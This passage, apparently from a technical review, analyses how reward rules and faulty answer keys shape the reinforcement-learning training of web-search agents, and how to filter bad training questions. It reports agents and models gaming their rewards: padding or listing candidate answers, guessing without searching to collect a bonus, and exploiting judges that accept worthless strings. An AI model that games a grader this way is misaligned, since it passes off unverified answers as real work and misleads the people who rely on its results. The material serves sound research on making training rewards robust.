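With partial credit, naming all three candidates has a higher expected reward than naming one whenever the judge gives such a list more than half the full reward (0.40 / 0.80). On the scale that Nong and colleagues use, the expected reward for listing is therefore higher if the judge rates the list "mostly correct" and the same if it rates the list "partially correct". The search bonus doesn't change this comparison, because it multiplies the answer reward by the same factor either way.

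The F1 row balances precision and recall over words instead of whole answers. If all the names have the same number of words, share none, and are separated only by commas, a list of m names that includes the key scores 2/(m + 1). Two names therefore score 2/3 if one is the key. With a 0.65 chance of that, the expected score is about 0.43, slightly more than the agent gets for committing to one name. F1 penalizes long lists, but adding a second candidate still raises the expected score if it is more than half as likely as the first.

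### Rewarding only committed answers

The simplest remedy is to give no reward to a response with more than one distinct candidate. A more general version also works when the key has several entries. Let A be the set of candidates in the response and K the set of stored answers:

- The lenient rule accepts the response if A and K have at least one member in common. Adding a candidate to A can only raise the chance of acceptance.
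- The strict rule accepts the response if A has at least one member and every member of A is in K. Adding a candidate to A can only lower the chance of acceptance.

Under the strict rule, the agent does best by naming only its most likely answer. The judge has to count two names for the same lighthouse as one candidate, or the rule will penalise the agent for giving a helpful alias.

When K is incomplete, the strict rule penalises the most thorough and candid response. Suppose the lighthouse question leaves out the height clue, so that Carrow Point and Skellin Rock both fit, but the key lists only Carrow Point. An agent that finds and reports both gets 0, whereas the lenient rule would give it full reward. If it names one of them at random, it gets 0.5 on average. An agent that happens to find Carrow Point first and never looks further gets 1.

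The lenient rule is still the worse choice, because it rewards listing several candidates whenever the agent is unsure, even if the key is perfect. The strict rule penalises a correct list only when the key omits a valid answer, and adding the missing answer to the key fixes that.

Neither rule discourages guessing. A committed guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.40 on average, while admitting that the search failed usually earns nothing. For example, *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge with a "not attempted" category but gives those responses a reward of 0, the same as wrong ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this kind of reward leads models to guess an answer and then check it, because doing so always beats giving up.

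Rewarding agents for abstaining can make them abstain too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed reward of only 0.05 for declining to answer led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of questions when reinforcement learning began without a first round of imitation learning. A reward that depended on how often an earlier version of the agent had solved each question worked better. In an agent that had first learned by imitation, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

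### Measured error rates

Model judges can be very accurate on ordinary answers. The *FineVerify* team reviewed 200 randomly chosen verdicts by GPT-5.4-mini and disagreed with one. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, but that is below the 5% error rate the team found among BrowseComp-Plus questions. A good judge may therefore make fewer mistakes than the answer keys it grades against.

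A low overall error rate can hide how often a judge accepts wrong answers. *QUEST* compared 110 verdicts by its automatic evaluators with human labels and found two errors, both of them wrong answers that the evaluators had accepted. That is an error rate of 1.8%, but if only 20 of the 110 answers had been wrong, the evaluators would have accepted 10% of the wrong answers. These evaluators are generated programs that check an answer against many separate criteria, so the result may not carry over to a judge that compares one answer with one key.

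Judges agree less with human labels when they have to assess more than whether an answer matches the key. In *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to use several tools in parallel, the judge agreed with human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about utility, in a sample of 100 rollouts. *ParaAgent* concludes that the judge is reliable enough for training. But about one in nine of even the quality verdicts is wrong by the human labels, and an agent can learn to exploit the errors if they follow a pattern.

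None of these audits gives an error rate for hedged answers. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by sorting answers into eight classes. Two of these cover answers that add something to the key. Such an answer is over-inclusive but valid if the addition is true and relevant, and over-inclusive and invalid if it is false or unsupported. A list with one right lighthouse and two wrong ones fits best in the invalid class, which Yotkova and colleagues rank below a partial answer with no errors.

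They also built an automatic score that uses a smaller language model to test whether the key and the answer imply each other. An exact answer scored higher than an invalid one 98% of the time, but an over-inclusive valid answer outscored an over-inclusive invalid one only 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The score isn't a model judge, and a judge with clear instructions might do much better. Still, the result shows that a method can separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly and have trouble with right answers that include false additions.

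### Which loopholes training finds

A judge's accuracy depends on the mix of answers it grades, and training changes that mix. Suppose a judge agrees with human graders on everything except lists of candidates that contain the key, which it accepts and they reject. If 1% of answers are such lists, it agrees with them 99% of the time. If training raises that share to 40%, the same judge agrees with them only 60% of the time.

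Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how to predict which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit. They trained a small language model on maths problems with a model judge as the only source of reward, while a separate program, hidden from the model, checked the answers. They considered 14 kinds of worthless response that some judges accept, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each kind, they calculated its exposure, the number of such responses that the judge would reward in one training step:

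exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this kind × share of these that the judge accepts

A wrong answer that the judge always accepts does no harm if the model never produces it. With 256 responses per step, a string that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time but the model produces only once in 10,000 responses leads to an average of about 0.02 wrong acceptances per step. If the model gives a hedged answer 5% of the time and the judge wrongly accepts 30% of those, the average is 3.84, more than 160 times as many.

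The model learned to exploit a loophole in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first loophole it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one the judge accepted most often. Lyu and colleagues calculated how often exposure and the judge's ordinary accuracy each ranked an exploited loophole above an unexploited one. Exposure scored 0.974, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and accuracy scored 0.379, which is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

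A judge that grades ordinary answers more accurately can still be easier to exploit. One judge graded 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers correctly and another 93.3%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. But the more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

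Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On such problems, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group, so it strongly influences training. Search agents often train on questions of similar difficulty. Chang and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that their agent solved one to three times in eight attempts.

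The experiment is a limited guide to browsing agents because the model almost never produced the worthless responses on its own (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers added them to its earlier training data. An uncertain search agent may well list candidates without such data, which would make listing easier to discover during training. A developer can test this inference by counting how often the untrained agent hedges, and can then measure how often the judge accepts lists containing the key and two wrong candidates. Together, the two rates indicate how vulnerable the setup is to this problem before training begins.

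### Evidence from search-agent training

There is little direct evidence that search agents give more hedged answers as they train, and most of it comes from rewards based on matching words. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) report the closest case in *MaskSearch*. They first rewarded an agent for the share of the key's words that appeared in its answer, and the agent learned to pad its answers. When they added a length penalty, it turned to listing possible answers.

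This is partly because the penalty applies only when an answer is more than eight times as long as the key. If the key is "Carrow Point", an answer can have up to 16 words without being penalized, which is enough to name all eight lighthouses in the table. Wu and colleagues solved the problem by using a model judge that gave each answer 0 or 1.

Two other projects report longer answers, though not specifically lists of candidates. *R1-Searcher* (2025) tried rewarding any response that contained the key, and its model often produced long responses with irrelevant information. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that its model wrote excessively long answers to improve the chance of including the right one. It describes the reward as an exact match, but a true exact match would reject a longer answer, so the program probably checked for the key anywhere in the response. *ZeroSearch* switched to an F1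 score based on the words shared by the answer and the key.

These cases show that agents learn to pad or list when the reward allows it. Together with the reward calculation, they suggest that a lenient model judge would have the same effect, but the known cases of gaming in training with model judges involve other tricks. Chang and colleagues gave a small bonus for putting an answer in the required box, and their agent learned to collect it by guessing without searching. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* warns that weaker judges may accept wrong answers that are excessively long, but it doesn't report how often this happens. Developers could check for listing by recording the number of distinct candidates in each final answer throughout training.

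## What reinforcement learning does with a wrong or incomplete key

The usual training method for browsing agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts each question several times, and the training program converts each rollout's reward r into an advantage A, which measures how it compares with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

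Training makes everything the agent wrote in a rollout, including its reasoning, search queries and final answer, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### One guess in a group of eight

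In the lighthouse question, the writer misread 1892 as 1872 and stored Hallin Ness as the key. Suppose the agent checks the dates in seven of eight rollouts and correctly answers Carrow Point, but in the eighth it runs out of searches and guesses Hallin Ness. The eighth rollout gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.3307.

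- The guess gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.3307 ≈ +2.65.
- Each sound answer gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.3307 ≈ −0.38.

Some programs use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35. In general, if k of G rollouts match the key, each match gets √((G − k)/k) and each of the others gets −√(k/(G − k)).

| Rollouts out of 8 that match the key | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each of the others |
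|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers let an agent learn from a rare success when the key is sound, but when the key is wrong they reinforce a rare guess that matches it. Once seven of the eight rollouts give the wrong key's answer, Hallin Ness, the one that still finds Carrow Point gets −2.65.

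An incomplete key does less harm than a wrong one. In the version without the height clue, the key lists only Carrow Point, although Skellin Rock also fits. If two rollouts answer Carrow Point, four answer Skellin Rock and two are wrong, the first two get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training still rewards only correct answers, but it penalizes the four Skellin Rock answers as much as the two wrong ones. The agent may also learn whatever habit led to the keyed answer, such as preferring the better-known lighthouse.

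If no rollout matches the key, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question, but the developer still pays for the searches. Deng and colleagues report 170 retrieval calls per failed attempt. At that rate, eight rollouts take 1,360 calls, which cost roughly a dollar at the price per search estimated for SearchGym, plus the cost of running the model. Some training programs discard such groups of rollouts, but only after the rollouts are finished.

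When every rollout fails, the training signal is exactly zero only if the reward depends solely on the answer's correctness. If all eight rollouts fail and one also incurs DeepDive's small penalty for repetitive searching, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65, however small the penalty is.

### Active and inactive wrong keys

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label, such as a wrong answer key, active if the model being trained has some chance of producing it, and inactive otherwise. WebSailor's sample question about South American music has a Paris street as its answer key, which is almost certainly inactive. Hallin Ness is active because it meets two of the three clues and a model could reach it by misreading just one date.

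A language model gives almost any short answer some tiny probability, so in practice a wrong key matters when at least one rollout matches it. If each rollout gives the wrong key with probability p, the chance of at least one match in eight rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 0.8% for p = 0.1%, 8% for p = 1% and 83% for p = 20%. A key that no rollout matches at first can still be matched later, as training on other questions changes what the agent tends to answer.

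Yang and colleagues compared inactive and active labels by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were strings that the model was unlikely to write. For the active labels, they waited for the model to make a mistake during training and then stored that mistake as the answer. They also tested a remedy, online label refinement, which replaces a stored answer with the one that most rollouts give. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The model's average before training was 24.8.

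| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with refinement | Active | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Active labels did more damage at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. Between 30% and 70%, the difference was under two points in mathematics but five to eight points on three benchmarks from other fields. With refinement, the model did better with 50% active labels than with 30%, so these scores probably vary by a few points by chance.

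The refinement has two conditions. The majority answer's share of the rollouts must have been rising over successive passes through the data, and that answer must have been the majority answer more often than any other so far. In the run with 50% active labels, over 90% of the majority answers that met both conditions were correct.

This remedy may work less well for browsing questions. Its theoretical justification assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the stored wrong one. On a hard browsing question, the model may well give a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one. The method also replaces one stored answer with another, so a question with two valid answers would still have an incomplete key.

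### Wrong labels in mathematics and database queries

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose stored answers were all wrong. The wrong answers were mistakes the model itself had made and was likely to repeat. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems), 10.0 lower on the AIME competition and 8.5 lower on the AMC. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

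The average loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO with half the labels wrong. None beat the ordinary version by more than two points on every benchmark.

Results were even worse when the stored answers were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, with the model ending up 7 to 28 points below its starting accuracy. This seems odd if most of these random labels were inactive. The model may occasionally have matched one by chance, and a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87. Training would then reward whatever careless reasoning had produced the match.

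Zhu and Kang's second experiment used human errors in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with database queries meant to answer them. They checked 600 of the pairs by hand and corrected 372, or 62%. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower in accuracy on a corrected test set.

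Of these experiments, this one most resembles training on synthetic browsing questions, because its errors arose naturally, partly from ambiguous wording. But its 62% error rate is very high, and a browsing dataset with 5% or 10% wrong keys should lose much less performance.

### The claims that wrong rewards do little harm

Several earlier results had suggested that label quality hardly matters. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes the best-known one: Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved greatly even when rewards were random, based only on format, or wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

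Zhu and Kang dispute the claim about wrong labels. They re-checked the dataset that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, which made the experiment an unreliable test of wrong labels. For some problems the key was incomplete, listing only one of several valid answers. In other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the answer.

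The gains from random rewards need another explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random and incorrect rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but did little for Llama 3.1 8B, or even harmed it. The paper attributes this difference to contamination, meaning Qwen had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi summarise a test in which the models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems, and Llama only 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines clipping instead, a limit on how far each update can move the model, and argues that under random rewards the updates mainly change how varied the answers are. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Under any of these explanations, the gains are little evidence of whether a model can learn new skills from bad labels.

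Gupta and Joshi cite other evidence of robustness, from an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped rewards at random. A Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with none flipped. Flipping the rewards on a question reinforces every wrong answer, so no particular one gains much. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer each time, which is probably more harmful when the agent already leans towards that answer.

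That doesn't settle the matter, because Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of fixed labels in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* and found that models tolerated more wrong ones. They replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, in training sets that usually had 2,048 problems. Up to 30% wrong labels made little difference in most settings, and Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with as many as 70%. Llama models did worse when at least 50% of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, a subject they had probably seen less of. Llama models also learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones.

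The two findings are partly compatible, since a loss of a point or two at 10% can look like no difference on a graph. Tolerance of errors in the key evidently depends on how much the model already knew about the subject, so a browsing agent trained on obscure facts may tolerate fewer of them.

### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of how much error GRPO can bear. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that get the reward and FPR the share of wrong answers that get it. Everything then depends on the sign of

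J = TPR − FPR

If J is positive, correct answers get a higher average advantage than wrong ones, and training makes them more common. If J is zero, training produces no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In this theory, noise that leaves J positive slows learning but doesn't change its final result.

The experiment used Python programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter model, groups of eight, and random flips at set rates, with five runs per setting.

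| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model started at 12.8%. The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that rewarding wrong answers hurts performance more than rejecting correct ones. The runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

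El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that errors in the key make accuracy level off at a lower point if training includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, as it often does.

J can also be worked out for a single browsing question, assuming a perfect judge:

| Answer key | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | J |
|---|---|---|---|
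| True and complete | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| One of two valid answers, which agents find equally often | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Wrong and inactive | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Wrong and active, matching a fifth of the wrong answers | 0% | 20% | −0.2 |

An active wrong key therefore makes J negative for its own question even when J is high for the whole dataset. The agent can get better at searching in general while getting worse at that question. Experiments are needed to determine how far the bad habits spread to other questions.

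A statistical correction is little help with wrong keys, because knowing that 10% of them are wrong doesn't identify which ones. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate how often a reward model errs in each direction and adjust the advantages accordingly, which gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. But when Zhu and Kang gave a similar method the true error rates for their wrong labels, it brought no consistent improvement.

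None of these experiments trained a browsing agent. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies that examined errors in how agents' work is checked, and 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. GRPO's arithmetic is the same for browsing, but the losses may differ in size.

### How the reward teaches guessing

A wrong key needs a guess to make it active, and the reward for browsing questions encourages guessing in three ways.

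A wrong answer usually earns the same 0 as admitting failure, so the agent loses no reward by guessing (or by listing several candidates, where the judge allows it). The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty c for a wrong answer and give 0 for admitting failure. If matching the key earns 1, a guess then raises the expected reward only when its chance of matching exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 20% for c = 0.25 and 50% for c = 1.

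With a bad key, however, the penalty falls on sound answers. If all eight rollouts give an answer, the penalty changes nothing, because GRPO subtracts the mean and rescales, and the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38. But suppose the key is inactive, seven rollouts answer Carrow Point, and one gives up. The one that gave up now has the best reward in the group and gets an advantage of +2.65. The penalty therefore trains the agent to give up on a question that would otherwise have had no effect on training.

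The reward also gives full credit for an answer that the agent never verified. Zhang and colleagues print a rollout on a question that asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s, with clues that lead to the road through a Canadian city. The city was Kingston, but the agent considered Ottawa and possibly St. Paul. It had already found the road from the last few clues, so it answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission" after 21 rounds and was marked correct.

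The same habit fails on harder questions. The agent was asked for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with a novel. It spent 37 rounds without identifying the spy, then settled on an American columnist who writes spy novels and answered "American". The correct answer is Australian. Nationalities are easy to guess, so if the pipeline had stored "American" by mistake, training would have given this rollout the full reward and given nothing to one that traced the spy and answered correctly.

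Finally, the model that writes a question and the agent that trains on it can make the same mistake. Suppose a confusing page leads the question writer to misread a date, and the agent misreads it the same way in 20% of rollouts. By the earlier formula, there is an 83% chance that at least one rollout in a group of eight matches the wrong key. Shared errors therefore matter most, since a mistake that only the question writer would make is likely to stay inactive.

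Zhu and Kang found that their model earned 149% more reward on labels taken from its own mistakes than on correct ones. Its answers also became shorter and less varied, and it solved fewer problems than before training when given several attempts at each. They call this a confirmation bias loop. Their setup is an extreme case because every label came from the model itself, but pipelines often use one family of models for several jobs, as SAGE did.

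### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

Zhang and colleagues propose citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), which give extra credit to rollouts that support their answers. Once a language model has split the question into single facts, a judge checks the agent's final response against each fact in three steps:

1. The response must name every entity that the fact involves.
2. The web pages that the response cites must support the fact, with at most 20 pages counted.
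3. The fact must connect to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The third step stops an agent from collecting credit for true statements about unrelated things. The rubric score is the share of facts that pass all three. If R_o is the ordinary reward of 0 or 1, and R_r is the rubric score divided by the highest one in the group, the combined reward is

R = (1 − α) · R_o + α · R_o · R_r

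With the paper's setting of α = 0.3, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 if its evidence is the best in the group and 0.7 if it has no evidence.

They trained two agents on DeepDive's 2,234 questions with this reward and with plain GRPO. The table shows BrowseComp accuracy under two limits on how much text the agent can work through. Training used the lower limit.

| Agent | Text limit (tokens) | Before reinforcement learning | Plain GRPO | With CaRR |
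|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 64,000 | 7.7% | 12.9% | 13.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 128,000 | 14.1% | 14.7% | 17.5% |
| 30 billion parameters | 64,000 | 12.2% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 128,000 | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |

The gains at 64,000 tokens could be chance, but the larger agent's gain of 5.9 points at 128,000 is too large for that. Plain GRPO made that agent worse when it had more room to search, probably because it had learned to stop early. Its number of tool calls gradually fell during training, while with CaRR the number rose after an initial dip. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all the larger agents solved, the agent established 4.5 of about 10 facts per question before training, 4.0 after training with plain GRPO, and 5.2 after training with CaRR.

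This is good evidence that outcome rewards alone encourage shortcuts and that CaRR reduces them. CaRR doesn't help when the key is false, however, because R_o multiplies both terms of the reward. If the key is wrongly set to Hallin Ness, an agent that answers Carrow Point and documents all three clues gets R_o = 0, so R = 0.

The bonus doesn't even reduce the advantage of a lone guess. Suppose the guess matches the wrong key without any evidence and earns 0.7, while the seven sound answers earn 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which has also shrunk to 0.7 of its previous value, so the advantages are still +2.65 for the guess and −0.38 for each sound answer. The same happens when a shortcut is the only success in its group. CaRR makes a difference only when at least two rollouts match the key. If one has full evidence and the other none, their advantages are about +2.10 and +1.30,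 compared with +1.73 for both under plain GRPO.

If every rollout received rubric credit regardless of its answer, a sound answer would still earn some reward when the key is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried this for a different reason, and the smaller agent's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. When few rollouts in a group succeed, this method gives a positive advantage to some answers that don't match the key, and since most keys are presumably right, most of those answers are probably wrong.

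The rubric scores could still help find bad keys. The facts come from the question without the key, and the program already scores every rollout to find the highest score in the group. If several rollouts support nearly all the clues and agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth checking. The developer could set that question aside instead of training on it.

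## Filtering questions before training

Developers can remove many bad answer keys before an agent trains on them. They usually have a language model attempt each question, then compare its answer with the key. Pipelines differ in the evidence they give the model and in how they handle disagreement, and these choices determine which flaws a check can find.

| Check | What it compares | Flaws it can detect | Flaws it misses |
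|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without tools | a remembered answer and the key | questions that need no search | wrong keys, second valid answers |
| Answer again from the source pages | a fresh answer and the key | keys that don't follow from the pages | errors in the pages, other valid answers elsewhere |
| Solve with a search engine | several answers and the key | questions with no findable answer, many wrong keys | wrong keys that the solver reproduces |
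| Repeat the attempt | the answers with one another | ambiguous questions | wrong keys, if the answers agree |
| Test competing answers | each proposed answer and the clues | second valid answers, wrong keys | valid answers that no agent proposes |

### Answering again from the source pages

*TRACE* hides the key from the model that checks it. The pipeline writes each question from a document and several related ones, and a program confirms that the reasoning behind it cites at least two pages. A language model then rejects questions that a single page or a trivial query would answer. In a separate call, a model gets the question and the source documents without the proposed answer and works out its own. The pipeline discards the question unless this answer matches the proposed one, allowing for small differences in wording.

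If a misread date made Hallin Ness the answer key, a checker rereading the same pages would probably find the correct date and answer Carrow Point, if the pages mention it. If Hallin Ness is the only lighthouse in the documents, the checker may name it anyway.

*S³-R1* (2026), a project on training search agents with synthetic questions, also tests whether the agent's search engine can find the evidence. The model that wrote each question then answers it twice, once from the source material and once from the documents that BM25 returns. The project keeps the question if the two answers share enough words, as measured by F1. The team chose F1 over an exact match to avoid discarding too many questions, but a low threshold can let errors through. For example, "14 March 1874" and "14 March 1878" share two of their three words, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

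*REDSearcher* submits each question to a search engine and drops it if the answer key appears in none of the top 50 snippets. This removes questions with little evidence online, but it also favours questions that can be answered by searching for their exact wording. To avoid both problems, a developer could also reject questions whose key appears in the first few results.

Thakur and colleagues filtered ORBIT's 44,100 pairs with two checks. In the first, DeepSeek-V3.1 looked for evidence for its own answers, which left 27,100 pairs. In the second, a small Qwen model worked from the pages that DeepSeek had cited, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b retried the questions on which Qwen's answer didn't match the key. This left 19,790 pairs, or 45% of the original set. According to the paper, the models in the second check also receive the answer, although they have to reason independently, which would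 make this check weaker than the one in *TRACE*.

The checks also reject sound questions. Thakur and colleagues reviewed 400 to 500 rejected pairs by hand, with help from ChatGPT, and restored 210. If those pairs were typical, the second stage rejected between 3,000 and 4,000 usable questions.

### Attempting the question with a search engine

Many pipelines have a search agent attempt each question several times. *WebShaper* makes five attempts at each seed question and keeps the question if at least one attempt matches the answer key. *REDSearcher* applies the same rule to a strong agent's attempts and records the share that match as a measure of confidence.

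*SearchArt* first has a baseline model answer questions from memory, and removes or gives lower priority to those it gets right even once. The same model then tries again with search tools. A stronger agent tries the questions that the baseline solved in at most half of its attempts, and the pipeline discards any that the stronger agent never solves. *SearchArt* notes that a question the baseline never solves may be too hard, or may have a wrong key, too little evidence or several valid answers.

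*SAGE* gives a rough breakdown of such failures, which occurred in 29% of its first drafts. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the search records of the question writer and the solver, and attributed 74% of the failures to the solver, 19% to the question writer and 7% to ambiguity. The solver's failures were mostly due to not retrieving the right page. By these figures, about 21% of all first drafts were sound questions that the solver failed, and 8% were faulty. The breakdown is uncertain because the same model wrote the questions, attempted them and judged what caused the failures.

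For questions modelled on ordinary users' requests, *SearchArt* discards those that get inconsistent answers across attempts. This can catch ambiguous questions. If the lighthouse question lacks its height clue, for example, some attempts may return Carrow Point and others Skellin Rock. But a hard question with only one valid answer can also get inconsistent answers. And if every attempt gives the same answer but it differs from the key, the question passes a consistency test even though the key may be wrong. A pipeline should therefore compare the attempts with the key as well as with one another.

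A solver's agreement with the answer key is weak evidence that the key is correct when the answer is easy to guess. *TRACE* prints five failed rollouts, four of them on counting questions whose key is 1 or 2. A solver that guessed evenly among 0, 1, 2 and 3 would have a 76% chance of matching such a key at least once in five attempts.

### Why agreement cleans easy data best

Suppose 15% of 10,000 questions have wrong keys. A solver attempts each question once, and the filter keeps the question if the solver's answer matches the key. If the solver matches 60% of the correct keys and 10% of the wrong ones, the filter keeps 5,100 questions with correct keys and 150 with wrong ones, so about 3% of the remaining keys are wrong.

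On very hard questions, the solver may match the key for only 10% of the sound questions, the same rate as for the flawed ones. The filter then discards 90% of the data and keeps 850 sound questions and 150 flawed ones, so the share of wrong keys stays at 15%.

In general, let w be the share of wrong keys before filtering, s the pass rate of sound questions and f the pass rate of flawed ones. Then

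share of wrong keys after filtering = w · f / (w · f + (1 − w) · s)

The filter helps only when s is greater than f. If the wrong key is an obvious guess, such as "American" for the journalist's nationality, f can exceed s, and filtering then raises the share of wrong keys. With s = 5% and f = 10%, that share rises from 15% to 26%.

The number of matches a pipeline requires also matters. The table assumes that each attempt independently matches the key 60% of the time on sound questions and 10% of the time on flawed ones.

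| Matches required | Sound questions kept | Flawed questions kept | Wrong keys afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a single attempt | 60% | 10% | 2.9% |
| At least one in five | 99% | 41% | 6.8% |
| At least three in five | 68% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| One or two in five | 31% | 40% | 19% |

Requiring at least one match in five keeps nearly all the sound questions, but it leaves more than twice the share of wrong keys that a single attempt does. Requiring three matches removes almost all the wrong keys. The rule in the last row selects questions that are solvable but not easy, and it leaves a higher share of wrong keys than the original data. If sound questions matched only 25% of the time per attempt, the same rule would leave about 10% wrong keys. If sound questions and those with wrong keys matched equally often, every rule in the table would leave 15%.

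Some filters keep a question if a solver matches its answer key at least once. If the solver resembles the agent being trained, such a filter removes mainly the wrong keys that the agent would rarely match, and keeps many of those it would match. The wrong keys that remain are the most likely to do harm, because they reward the agent for wrong answers.

### Showing that competing answers are wrong

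When a solver disagrees with the key, the pipeline can test the solver's answer against the clues. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a language model from DeepSeek, describes a pipeline that requires this check. One agent writes question-answer pairs about obscure entities. Several others, which use different versions of the model and different instructions, propose answers. A verification agent then searches for evidence and checks all the answers in several passes. It keeps a question only if the key is correct and every proposed answer is "verifiably incorrect".

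This rule tests uniqueness directly. Without the height clue, an agent might propose Skellin Rock, and the verifier would reject the question because Skellin Rock meets the remaining clues. With the height clue, the verifier could rule out Skellin Rock because it is only 22 metres tall. The rule can also catch a wrong key. If the answer key is Hallin Ness and an agent proposes Carrow Point, the verifier should find that Carrow Point fits the clues.

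Read literally, the rule also removes any question that at least one answering agent gets right. The remaining questions are hard, but no answering agent has reached their keys independently, so the keys depend entirely on the verifier's judgement. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 50,275 search tasks for training but gives no rejection rate for this step.

The verifier can rule out only the answers that an agent proposes. Zhao and colleagues ran search agents of differing ability on LoHoSearch, which should help if the agents give different answers. *REDSearcher* also discards questions when its agent finds a plausible alternative answer, but describes the check as "not a formal guarantee" of uniqueness.

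### Repairing drafts

A pipeline can also send a failed draft back to the question writer. In *SAGE*, the writer sees its own search records and the solver's, then writes a new question and answer. A draft passes if at least one of four attempts matches the key and the shortest successful attempt takes the requested number of searches. The pass rate rose from 18% for first drafts to 50% after three rounds of feedback. Generating new pairs three times without feedback raised it to 47%, so most of the improvement came from more tries.

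Feedback can also make the two agents less independent, because the writer could adopt the solver's mistaken answer as the new key. *SAGE* acknowledges that its one-match rule may let incorrect content through. More rounds of feedback didn't always produce better training data. A 7-billion-parameter agent scored 33.6% on the project's own test questions after training on first drafts, 38.1% with two rounds and 34.1% with three. The third-round questions may have been too hard to learn from or included more wrong keys.

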